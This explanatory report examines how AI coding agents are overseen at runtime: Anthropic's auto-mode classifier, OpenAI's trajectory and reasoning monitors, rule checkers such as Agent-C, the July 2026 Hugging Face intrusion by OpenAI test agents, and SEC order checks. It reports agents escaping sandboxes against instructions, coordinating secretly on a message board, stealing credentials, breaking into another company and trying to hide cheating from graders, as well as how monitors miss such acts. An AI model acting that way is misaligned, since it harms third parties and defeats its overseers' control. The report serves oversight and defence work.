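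Readers have good reason to discount the exact figures. Anthropic, which sells the product, designed and paid for the study. The testers were not guarding their own systems, so they had less reason to read each prompt than a developer whose customer records were at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual. Even if developers at work blocked such commands four times as often as the testers did, they would block about 54% of them, still far fewer than auto mode did.

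The dangerous commands were also clear cases, unlike the requests in the test by Ji and colleagues, so the 89% does not apply to ambiguous work. The study compares reviewers only by how many dangerous commands they blocked, and a monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The testers represent people who click through prompts, as many users do. They are less representative of someone who reads every command on an important system. Anthropic conceded in its March post that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backward for a user who reviews each action carefully.

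### Real sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with ones that used auto mode. Its safety software had already flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found harm of 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

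This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose the mode themselves. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions include more work that could cause serious harm, and they would look worse even if both kinds of review were equally good. The percentages also count only flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions are flagged more often for trivial reasons, a smaller share of the flagged sessions will involve serious harm, even if auto mode prevents none. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity, but that does not remove either problem.

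Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, ran a two-week pilot against the classifier, inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it the facts about repositories and unsaved work described earlier. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

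On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is the most convincing sign that the classifier improved, because Anthropic could not have fitted its changes to the held-out attacks. Anthropic points out that the 7% describes deliberately malicious attacks and should not be read as the miss rate on real work.

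A third company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But with the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves were resisting nearly all of these attacks and auto mode had little to stop. The attackers had also optimised their prompts against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks optimised against the newer models might succeed more often.

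### Willison's case for a sandbox

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely about AI tools, objected to auto mode the day it launched. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) argued that AI-based safeguards against prompt injection cannot be trusted because they are not deterministic, so they may allow an action one time and block it the next. He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files and network addresses they can reach, regardless of what any model approves.

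His example was a command that installs the packages on a project's own list, which auto mode allowed by default. If the list does not fix the version of each package, the command may fetch a new release that an attacker has tampered with. LiteLLM, a popular package, had suffered such an attack that morning. The current documentation still allows installation from a project's list. A sandbox could have prevented the bad package from sending passwords to the attacker, though it would not have kept the package out either.

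Willison later put the question to Anthropic's staff at a conference. According to Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they replied that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, and Cat Wu of Anthropic said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The Trajectory Labs result is consistent with that claim for the attacks it tested, but it does not answer the objection, because a low failure rate in tests is not a limit that holds regardless of the classifier's output.

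A deterministic check can still be wrong, as the airline's faulty baggage check showed. A sandbox can't detect that a user wanted only local branches deleted. It also needs maintenance because, according to Anthropic's March post, each new capability has to be configured.

Claude Code can use the two approaches together. Commands in the sandbox then have no network access until the agent names the addresses it needs and the classifier approves them for that one command. The operating system strictly enforces the list of approved addresses, but the classifier decides what is on it, so someone who shares Willison's doubts would want to write the list by hand.

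Fixed rules are also safer than instructions in the conversation. If a user tells the agent not to push any code, the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes. But the classifier rereads the conversation at every check, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If the shortened version omits the user's instruction, that protection is lost, while a fixed rule that forbids the push command still applies.

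### The default by December 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview for the Team plan on 24 March, and all users could switch auto mode on from 10 July. On 14 August, Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Later versions made it the default on every plan and for customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which was checked against the product on 12 November, confirms that interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan.

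Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including those at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health privacy law and those that a script starts with no person present. In a scripted run, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up a way to grant it or has chosen auto mode. In late October, Anthropic also said it would make auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

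Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed also don't leave messages to auto mode. The Nuro engineer, who uses auto mode for all his coding, reads each code review that Claude writes for a colleague before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has configured auto mode so that it never approves an email or a Slack message on his behalf.

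## Judging a whole sequence of actions: OpenAI's long-running model

Auto mode's classifier judges one action at a time. This works less well for an agent that runs for days, because acceptable actions can add up to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI had this problem in 2026 with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The company responded with a monitor that judges the agent's trajectory, the full sequence of steps in a task.

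### A public post against instructions

The model was already known for disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes what happened when employees began using it internally. In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. It was told to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way around the sandbox that should have blocked outside access, a point at which earlier models had given up.

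In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem by getting past a check on individual actions.

After pausing access to the model, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, made sessions easier for users to inspect, and added the trajectory monitor. It then restored limited access. In March, Tarre (2026) had reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that the company's monitor for coding agents reviewed sessions after they ended. When a session lasts several days, a review at the end serves only as a log.

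### Why approving each step does not approve the result

Suppose a shop lets its support agent refund up to $50 without asking anyone, and wants no customer to receive more than $200 a month. One customer keeps complaining, and the agent grants twelve refunds of $45 in one month. A check on each individual call allows all twelve because each is under $50, so the customer receives $540.

None of the twelve calls breaks the $50 rule. To catch the problem, the check needs the total so far:

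refunds already paid this month + this refund ≤ $200

With this rule, a gateway would allow four refunds, totaling $180, and block the fifth. But the rule covers only what its author thought to count. If the agent started handing out $45 vouchers after the block, the rule would let them through. Someone who read the whole conversation would probably notice that the vouchers had the same effect as refunds.

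### The monitor and its replay test

OpenAI's monitor checks the trajectory as it grows for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a security limit. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user inspects the steps and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A false positive therefore delays the job without ending it, which matters if the agent has been working for two days. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

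To test the monitor, OpenAI reran the model with the new safeguards in a small set of internal environments where the model had previously taken misaligned actions (ones that went against what people wanted from it). The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The post does not give the number of environments, catches or misses. Even a perfect score on a small set would leave a lot of doubt, as it did with AEGIS's 48 blocked attacks. OpenAI also knew about these failures when it designed the safeguards, so new kinds of failure might be harder to catch. Because the model had misbehaved in all of these environments, the test is a poor guide to how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work.

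The replays also did not reproduce the same behaviour each time, since the model's choices are partly random and OpenAI could not rebuild the environments exactly. If a replay contained no serious misbehaviour, the model may simply not have attempted any. A model may also recognise that it is in a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that this can make misbehaviour look more or less common than it is in real use.

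OpenAI graded its own result, and one of its three examples of a low-severity miss is debatable. The model ran a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and it did no harm only because the command happened to time out before taking effect. In the critical blog post *openai shares some alignment problems*, thezvi raises this case and objects more broadly that the company mostly catches the model's attempts and has not removed its motivation to make them. OpenAI says it has observed no serious circumvention since it restored access. thezvi points out that this wording suggests there have been less serious cases.

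### Rules about order

For some sequences no judgement is needed, because a rule can state exactly which step has to come first. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a program that enforces such rules on tool calls. In their simulated online shop, the agent must confirm a customer's identity before it reads an order. Written more formally:

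Every call that reads an order must come after a call that identified the order's owner.

Suppose a customer asks to return a camera and gives an order number.

1. The model writes a call to read the order.
2. Before the call runs, Agent-C adds it provisionally to the trace, its list of all tool calls so far with their inputs and outputs.
3. Agent-C passes the trace and the rules to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.
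4. The trace contains no identity check, so the rule cannot hold. Agent-C discards the call, and the model writes something else, such as a question about the customer's email address.
5. Once a lookup has identified the customer as the order's owner, Agent-C allows the call.

When the team used an AI judge called DynaGuard instead, the agent read the order straight away and disclosed the details to a customer it had not identified.

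Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace satisfies the rules before a call, it still satisfies them after any call that Agent-C allows, so the rules continue to hold however many calls the agent makes. Rules about future actions are harder to enforce. If an agent must close every file it opens, Agent-C can't check compliance when a file is opened. If the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C can only end the run with an error.

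The next table gives results for an agent running on the open model Qwen3-32B. The agent attempted 115 ordinary shop tasks and 17 in which the customer wanted something forbidden. It attempted each task three times.

| Check | Ordinary tasks where the agent followed the policy | Ordinary tasks completed within the policy | Forbidden requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
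| AgentSpec, an earlier rule system | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| DynaGuard, an AI judge | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |

The agent completed more tasks with Agent-C than without it, just as the airline agent completed more with its four checks. Agent-C also helped stronger models. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 5 of the 17 forbidden requests without a check and none with Agent-C.

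The scores of 100% and 0% are expected from the proof, so they mainly confirm that the software works. They do not show that the rules match the shop's policy, which allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. As printed in the paper, the rule accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, without checking that the customer has such a card. The shop's own software may check this, but Agent-C would enforce the rule equally well without that check.

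A larger AI judge might have done much better than DynaGuard, so its poor result doesn't show that rules always beat AI judges. The DynaGuard model in the test has 8 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the agent it was checking. Ordinary tasks took an average of 494 seconds with DynaGuard, 480 with Agent-C and 333 with no check.

### When a rule can guarantee prevention

Agent-C's guarantee depends on every tool call passing through it. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, sets out this and other conditions for monitors in general. The paper, from October, belongs to runtime verification, a field of computer science that checks running programs against a precise description of what they may do. A monitor prevents every forbidden effect if four conditions hold:

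1. Every effect passes through a point where the monitor can hold it back.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so the monitor always works from the true history.
3. The monitor rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, actually stops the action.

The proof starts from an empty history, which breaks no rule. A blocked action changes nothing, and an allowed action keeps the history within the rule, so the rule is never broken.

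The guarantee fails if any condition fails. Suppose a customer has received $120 and two agents each propose another $45 at the same time. Each check calculates a total of $165 and allows the refund, so the total rises to $210. Copilot Studio's default setting fails the fourth condition because the tool runs when the verdict is late. The GitHub post may be a case where the first condition would have failed, since a gateway rule against public posts would have had no effect if the model's way out of the sandbox also bypassed the gateway.

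Ferrando also separates attempts from effects. A blocked refund should not count towards the $200, because the customer never received it. If the rule were "the agent must never request a refund over the limit", a single blocked request would break it permanently. A monitor that blocks whenever its rule is broken would then reject every later refund, including valid ones. It is better to judge each request against what has happened and log the blocked attempts, so a reviewer can look for repeated tries.

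Ferrando built a working system and tested it on a scripted workflow for repairing a computer fault, in which no AI model chose the actions. One monitor required a recent approval and a recent checkpoint before a repair. Another examined where reports were going and what they contained. Each monitor alone let through two of six unsafe requests. Together they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe ones. Six constructed cases can't establish how often the system would miss a real problem, but they illustrate why one monitor may not be enough.

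In a second test, Ferrando removed the labels that linked each approval to an incident. The monitor then accepted an approval for one incident as permission to send a report about another. If two histories look identical to a monitor but need different verdicts, the monitor must get at least one of them wrong, whether it uses fixed rules or an AI model.

### What an AI judge can notice

A rule can't protect anything until somebody thinks of it. "Post results only on Slack" would have been easy to enforce as a rule, but it was an instruction for a single task, and few people would write formal rules for every task they give an agent. An AI judge can read the instruction as the user wrote it and check the GitHub post against it. The judge could also connect the vouchers with the refunds, but it might not.

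AI models may make rules easier to write. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the shop's written policy into Agent-C rules, and an agent running on a small model scored the same with these rules as with the handwritten ones. But a shop's policy is much more regular than open-ended research, so generating rules this way may not work for tasks like the speedrun.

Rules also work better with long histories. The refund rule needs only one running total, which is as accurate after 10,000 steps as after ten. An AI judge has to read the history, and reading all of it at every step would take a lot of computation. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its monitoring into a cascade, which Diario TI's *OpenAI* describes. Probes screen the model's internal activity, and an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags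 something, an investigating agent can read the full history. But if twelve refunds were spread over a month, the recent activity might look ordinary each time the reviewer read it, so the reviewer might never call in the investigating agent.

A company can use exact rules for the limits and orderings it can specify in advance, and the AI judge to look for other problems.

### When suspicion comes late

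The refund rule blocks the call that would exceed the limit, but an AI judge has no fixed limit to apply. It may classify three refunds as normal and not detect a problem until the agent proposes the seventh. By then the customer has received $270, and a pause can save only the remaining $270. A more sensitive judge would pause earlier, but it would also interrupt agents helping customers with three genuine complaints.

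Pausing a session does not undo the steps the model has already taken. OpenAI quickly closed the model's GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. Even a monitor that paused the session a minute after the submission might not have kept the result private.

An agent can do more damage when reviews are further apart. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, OpenAI runs the AI reviewer on its most advanced training runs and internal coding agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to save space. It is moving to checks at most 30 minutes apart. At 3.75 seconds a step, an agent can take 480 steps in that time.

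Somebody then has to respond. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expected staff to pause the work if they could not identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. When a model in training reached the internet in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A model could still take 288 steps in those 18 minutes.

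The stop itself is much faster. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November for its research computers. After an instruction to stop a job, Control Room cuts off the job's access to the model within 35 seconds, or about nine steps. A script the agent had already started might keep running, because it no longer needs the model.

Most of the delay therefore comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. The July monitor pauses the session itself instead of waiting for a person, but OpenAI has not said how quickly. In October, Diario TI reported that the company was still working on an automatic pause for critical alerts that nobody dismisses within 30 minutes. By November, monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

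A company could limit the harm from a monitor flagging a problem late by delaying only irreversible actions. The agent could keep editing files in its sandbox between reviews, but it could not post publicly or make a payment until the monitor had reviewed every earlier step.

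## Alerts that did not stop the agents: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two automatic alerts had already led OpenAI's staff to investigate the agents, and one OpenAI team had noticed odd behaviour earlier. The tests were nevertheless running when the break-in began.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access. The agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's research network that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, the agents used Artifactory to exchange messages with each other and to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging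 Face might hold the test's solutions and went looking for them there. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

| Date | Evidence | Who had it | What they could stop | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | An internal team | Not public | Not public |
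| 27 June | A port sweep (a search for open network connections) inside the research network | On-call responders | The evaluation run | The run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage of Artifactory, then signs that an intruder controlled it | Incident responders | Artifactory, the agents' passwords and the evaluations | Rebuild Artifactory and resume the evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory | Incident responders | The evaluation runs and ExploitGym as a whole | Stop them |

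The late-May sighting came about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI has not said which team it was or whom the team told.

On 27 June, responders traced the port sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The agents were probing OpenAI's own network rather than the program they had been given to attack, and OpenAI doesn't explain why the responders let the run continue. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so a port sweep can look like part of their task.

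The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before, so stopping the run that day would not have prevented that. But it would have stopped them before 29 June, when they are first confirmed to have run their own code on Artifactory.

The responders acted much more firmly on 5 July, when they took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' passwords and blocked the weakness the agents had used. The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or did not understand its importance, even though the June responders had found it eight days earlier. OpenAI therefore fixed one weakness and gave the same kind of agents another chance to find a new one.

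Another sign came at 12:56 UTC on 6 July, before the evaluations resumed, when the rebuilt Artifactory rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. Ferrando's advice to log blocked attempts, so that a reviewer can look for repeated tries, fits this case well. The agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, through a different weakness.

OpenAI's technical report mentions no further alert until 19 July. The company learned of the break-in a week after it happened, and Fortune (2026) called its monitoring inadequate.

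The alert at 12:03 on 19 July was about a later attack on OpenAI's own research network, not the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took full control of a machine outside their sandbox, and created a new administrator account. At 16 steps a minute, one agent could have taken more than 5,300 steps in that time. Three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent solved one of the test's challenges in the intended way.

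The next day, OpenAI's staff discovered the connection to Hugging Face when they found its passwords among the agents' files. They contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the passwords. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that only days earlier, OpenAI had asked Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI.

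OpenAI wrote in its first public account that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover the attack on OpenAI's own network, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to establish that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What Hugging Face detected

The agents first extracted passwords from one of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and ran their first command there at 16:07. Within 13 hours of that command, they had administrator access or similar control in several groups of servers. The last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. The intrusion lasted about 58 hours.

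Hugging Face had automatic monitoring throughout the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a language model sorts the company's security signals to separate real threats from everyday noise, and that a combination of these signals revealed the attack. But *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of the later technical account, says that several security tools produced signals during the attack and that the alerts were not given a high enough priority. Nobody connected the alerts while the attack was under way.

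These accounts are compatible if Hugging Face connected the signals only towards the end. The company has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week. This suggests weekend cover was part of the problem, although the company doesn't say so.

The signals were also hard to interpret. The agents compressed and scrambled much of their data and sent it through ordinary public websites. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys, according to noze. Investigators found the rest after working out how to unscramble the data. A live monitor that searched for known passwords would probably have missed most of them.

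Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' text filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters classified the requests by subject, so they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker preparing one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines, and says it finished in hours what would usually take days.

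### Fewer than three actions a minute

The attack on Hugging Face averaged 2.7 recovered actions a minute over 6,466 minutes, or one every 22 seconds, although AI-driven attacks are often described as too fast for people to follow. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's figure of about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face's interactive replay of the attack, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact count as 17,613.

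The daily counts in noze's summary add up to the same total:

| Day | Recovered actions | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 2.9 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 2.7 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 1.3 |

If each action took ten seconds to review, reviewers working in shifts, one at a time, could have kept up with the average rate of actions even on the busiest day.

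Daily averages don't show bursts of activity, however. On infected servers, a program checked for new commands every five seconds, and OpenAI counts 41 servers on which the agents ran code. If all 41 had received a command within the same five seconds, a reviewer would have needed almost seven minutes to read the commands. The total number of actions is also a minimum, since it includes only those that Hugging Face could recover.

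A more serious problem is that nobody had the 17,613 actions in one list at the time. A person could have read them as fast as they happened, but would first have had to find them. Many took place on another company's machines, and Hugging Face obtained those logs only while it was fighting the intrusion. The rest were mixed in with the normal traffic of a large website.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Hugging Face says that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders", because agents can test more routes, replace failed ones faster and leave more evidence to interpret. The weekend of 11 July fits that description, as the agents spread from one server to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

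The responders at OpenAI had time to stop the agents, but they did not recognise how serious the behaviour was. Two weeks passed between the June alert and the break-in, and nearly two days passed between the decision to rebuild Artifactory and the decision to restart the evaluations.

### Safeguards missing from the evaluation

OpenAI ran the evaluation without several protections that it uses in its products:

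- classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests;
- the standard instructions that tell a model to stay within its task;
- auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions before they run.

It left out the classifiers on purpose, because ExploitGym is meant to measure the most that a model can do, and a classifier that blocked hacking would have prevented the test.

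OpenAI says these classifiers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. That is probably true but not very informative, because the classifiers would also have flagged agents that attacked only the software they were assigned. To be useful here, a monitor has to distinguish an attack on the test program from an attack on another company.

Auto-review looks more promising. In early experiments, OpenAI ran it on records from the incident, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI has not published how many permitted actions auto-review would also have flagged, which matters a lot in a test where almost everything the agent does looks like an attack.

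The standard instructions also seem to help. In a new test based on the incident, agents given these instructions and OpenAI's product software attacked outside systems less than a hundredth as often in the best case. These measures make an attack less likely but do not stop one, and OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary.

A fourth protection, monitoring of the model's written reasoning, was also missing. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many models in training and on most of its internal coding agents, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they did not run on the evaluations in this incident. The argument for leaving out the classifiers does not apply to these monitors, because a monitor that only reads and sends alerts doesn't change the agent's score. OpenAI could have measured the model's full ability while monitoring it.

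### What the agents wrote while they worked

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A reasoning monitor is a second model that reads this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI's monitor also reads the agent's tool calls, and looks for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around security limits.

An agent's reasoning can show intent that its commands do not. A request to a Hugging Face address could be an ordinary download, but one agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and added that this might be outside its task. OpenAI had some of the agents' plans in plain English, while Hugging Face had to reconstruct them from scrambled traffic.

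Some agents found the message board, described what was happening there as clearly unethical, and refused to join in. An alert triggered by one of these refusals could have exposed the agents that were taking part.

But an agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor, which is why Claude Code's auto mode withholds it from the classifier. In this incident, for example, one agent recognised that it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A monitor might accept that claim of permission unless it read the reasoning carefully enough to notice the earlier doubt.

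Reasoning monitors also depend on what a model writes. The agents in this case wrote very openly. Some tried to erase or alter their outputs to hide their cheating from the software that graded the test, and they described these plans explicitly in their reasoning. None of the attempts that OpenAI found changed the records available to its monitors. If a model wrote less, or wrote something misleading, the monitor would have little more than the model's actions to judge by.

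The stored reasoning also contained warnings from before the evaluation. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed old training records, which had served only as a log at the time, and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings when their normal tools failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training sometimes rewarded them for it.

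### Would an earlier alert have helped?

OpenAI claims that the reasoning monitor it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running in July.

The claim is plausible. If the break-in is dated from the first stolen passwords, at 04:38 on 11 July, the alert would have arrived before 04:38 on 10 July. By then the agents had been using the internet for two days and writing openly about it, but they did not find the 14 Hugging Face passwords they later used until 09:41 on 10 July. Stopping the runs in time could well have prevented the break-in.

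But this is a claim about what would have happened, and OpenAI made it already knowing what to look for. OpenAI says it used its investigation's findings to improve how well its monitoring recognises this kind of behaviour in old records. It doesn't say how much that work had improved the monitor in the claim. A fairer test would use a monitor built before the incident, or a new incident of a different kind.

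OpenAI also gives no false positive rate. If agents attempted each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks ten times and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the runs, there would be about 90 false alarms. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 45 hours. A team handling that many alerts might start dismissing them, especially in a test where agents are supposed to hack.

The claim's biggest weakness is its assumption that the responders would have acted. The real alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, far earlier than the hypothetical one, and the staff who investigated it let the run continue. An alert that quoted the agents' own words would have been harder to dismiss than one about a port sweep, but someone would still have had to decide to stop the run.

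OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its shorter post published the same day says they "should have". The second wording is closer to an admission that the failure was in the response, and the facts support it.

### The new rules for responding

OpenAI's response plan changes what the company monitors and what staff must do after an alert. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for training and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, it requires them for all work with tools.

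This plan includes the 30-minute targets for raising an alert and for ruling out a false alarm. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment themselves.

The most important change is that responders must now stop a run after a severe alert unless they can show that nothing is wrong. In June they could leave the run going unless they found a reason to stop it. The port sweep and the message board were both real, so the June responders would have struggled to call that alert false.

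The rule would have bound them only if the system had rated the alert as severe. In August, OpenAI was still deciding which behaviours belong in each category, but its list of examples includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which describes the message board well. The plan also sets out who must take part in a response and who can approve restarting the work. If OpenAI applies the plan properly, a team that notices something like the late-May activity should know whom to tell, and the people deciding on a restart should know what the team saw.

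These limits are much better than the response on 19 July, but still slow compared with the agents. An agent that does something bad just after one of the half-hourly reviews that OpenAI was introducing for its most advanced training runs could keep working for 90 minutes, even if the next review catches it: 30 minutes until that review, up to 30 for the notification and up to 30 for the decision. On 11 July, the agents took only 26 minutes to go from stealing the first passwords to sharing them on the message board.

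Besides the automatic pause for unanswered alerts, OpenAI wants severe problems to eventually trigger a shutdown without a human decision. This seems sensible for evaluations, because a false alarm would waste some computing time and delay a result, whereas the July agents got into another company's servers. An automatic shutdown would be harder to justify for a customer's agent in the middle of urgent work.

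An automatic shutdown still has to cover everything the agents have started. On 20 July, responders had to shut down six groups of programs the agents had launched, remove 22 administrator accounts they had created, and disable 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Stopping only the model would have left all of these in place.

### The September incident

In September, an alert came 15 minutes after another OpenAI model reached the internet during training, whereas in July, agents had used the internet for more than 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate.

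This is better evidence than the claim about what the new monitor would have done in July, because the system had to catch an escape nobody had shown it in advance. But it is a single case, and the public learns only about escapes that somebody noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how many the system misses.

The model also made an outside connection before the monitor reacted, because the network restrictions that OpenAI had tightened after July failed to block it. Fifteen minutes is fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that takes days, like the one at Hugging Face, but too slow to stop a model from sending a password or a private file in its first request.

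## Two legal rules: blocking orders in stock markets and logging under the EU AI Act

OpenAI wrote its own rules for when to stop an agent, but in US stock trading the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set the rules for blocking orders. Long before AI agents existed, trading programs had become too fast for people to check, so in 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to automatically check electronic orders and block any that fail. The European Union's AI Act requires logs and people who can intervene for some AI systems, but it doesn't require a check before each action.

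### Why brokers have to check orders first

A broker is a firm that trades on an exchange for its customers or for itself. By 2010 some brokers offered "naked" access, in which a customer's program sent orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name. The broker was legally responsible for these trades but might not know about them until later.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent:

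1,000 orders × 120 seconds = 120,000 orders, worth $720 million

This applies the earlier formula for actions completed before a stop to a much higher rate. An agent that takes a step every 3.75 seconds would take 32 steps in those two minutes.

Under the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, a broker must reject any order that would take a customer over a credit limit, or the broker's own trading over a capital limit. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker has to control these financial checks itself, so it can't rely on a hedge fund's promise that the fund's software has already checked the orders.

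The check has to be automatic in nearly all cases. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker who takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades by hand on the exchange floor may also check it by hand. If any electronic system helps carry out the trade, software must check the order. The rule covers all orders for securities on an exchange, whether a person or a program creates them. When an AI agent buys shares through a US broker, the law therefore already requires a check that can block the order.

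### One order against a credit limit

Suppose a broker gives a customer a credit limit of $1,000,000. The customer has bought $600,000 of shares today and has orders for another $250,000 waiting on the exchange, where they may or may not find a seller. The customer's program now sends an order for 10,000 shares at $20, or $200,000. Before the order goes to the exchange, the broker's software adds up:

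$600,000 + $250,000 + $200,000 = $1,050,000

The total exceeds the limit, so the software rejects the order.

If the software had counted only completed purchases, it would have calculated a total of $800,000 and let the order through. The customer would have gone $50,000 over the limit once all the waiting orders found sellers. One firm asked the SEC to allow this method, but the SEC insisted on counting orders when they are sent, because a fast program can send many orders before the first trades are complete.

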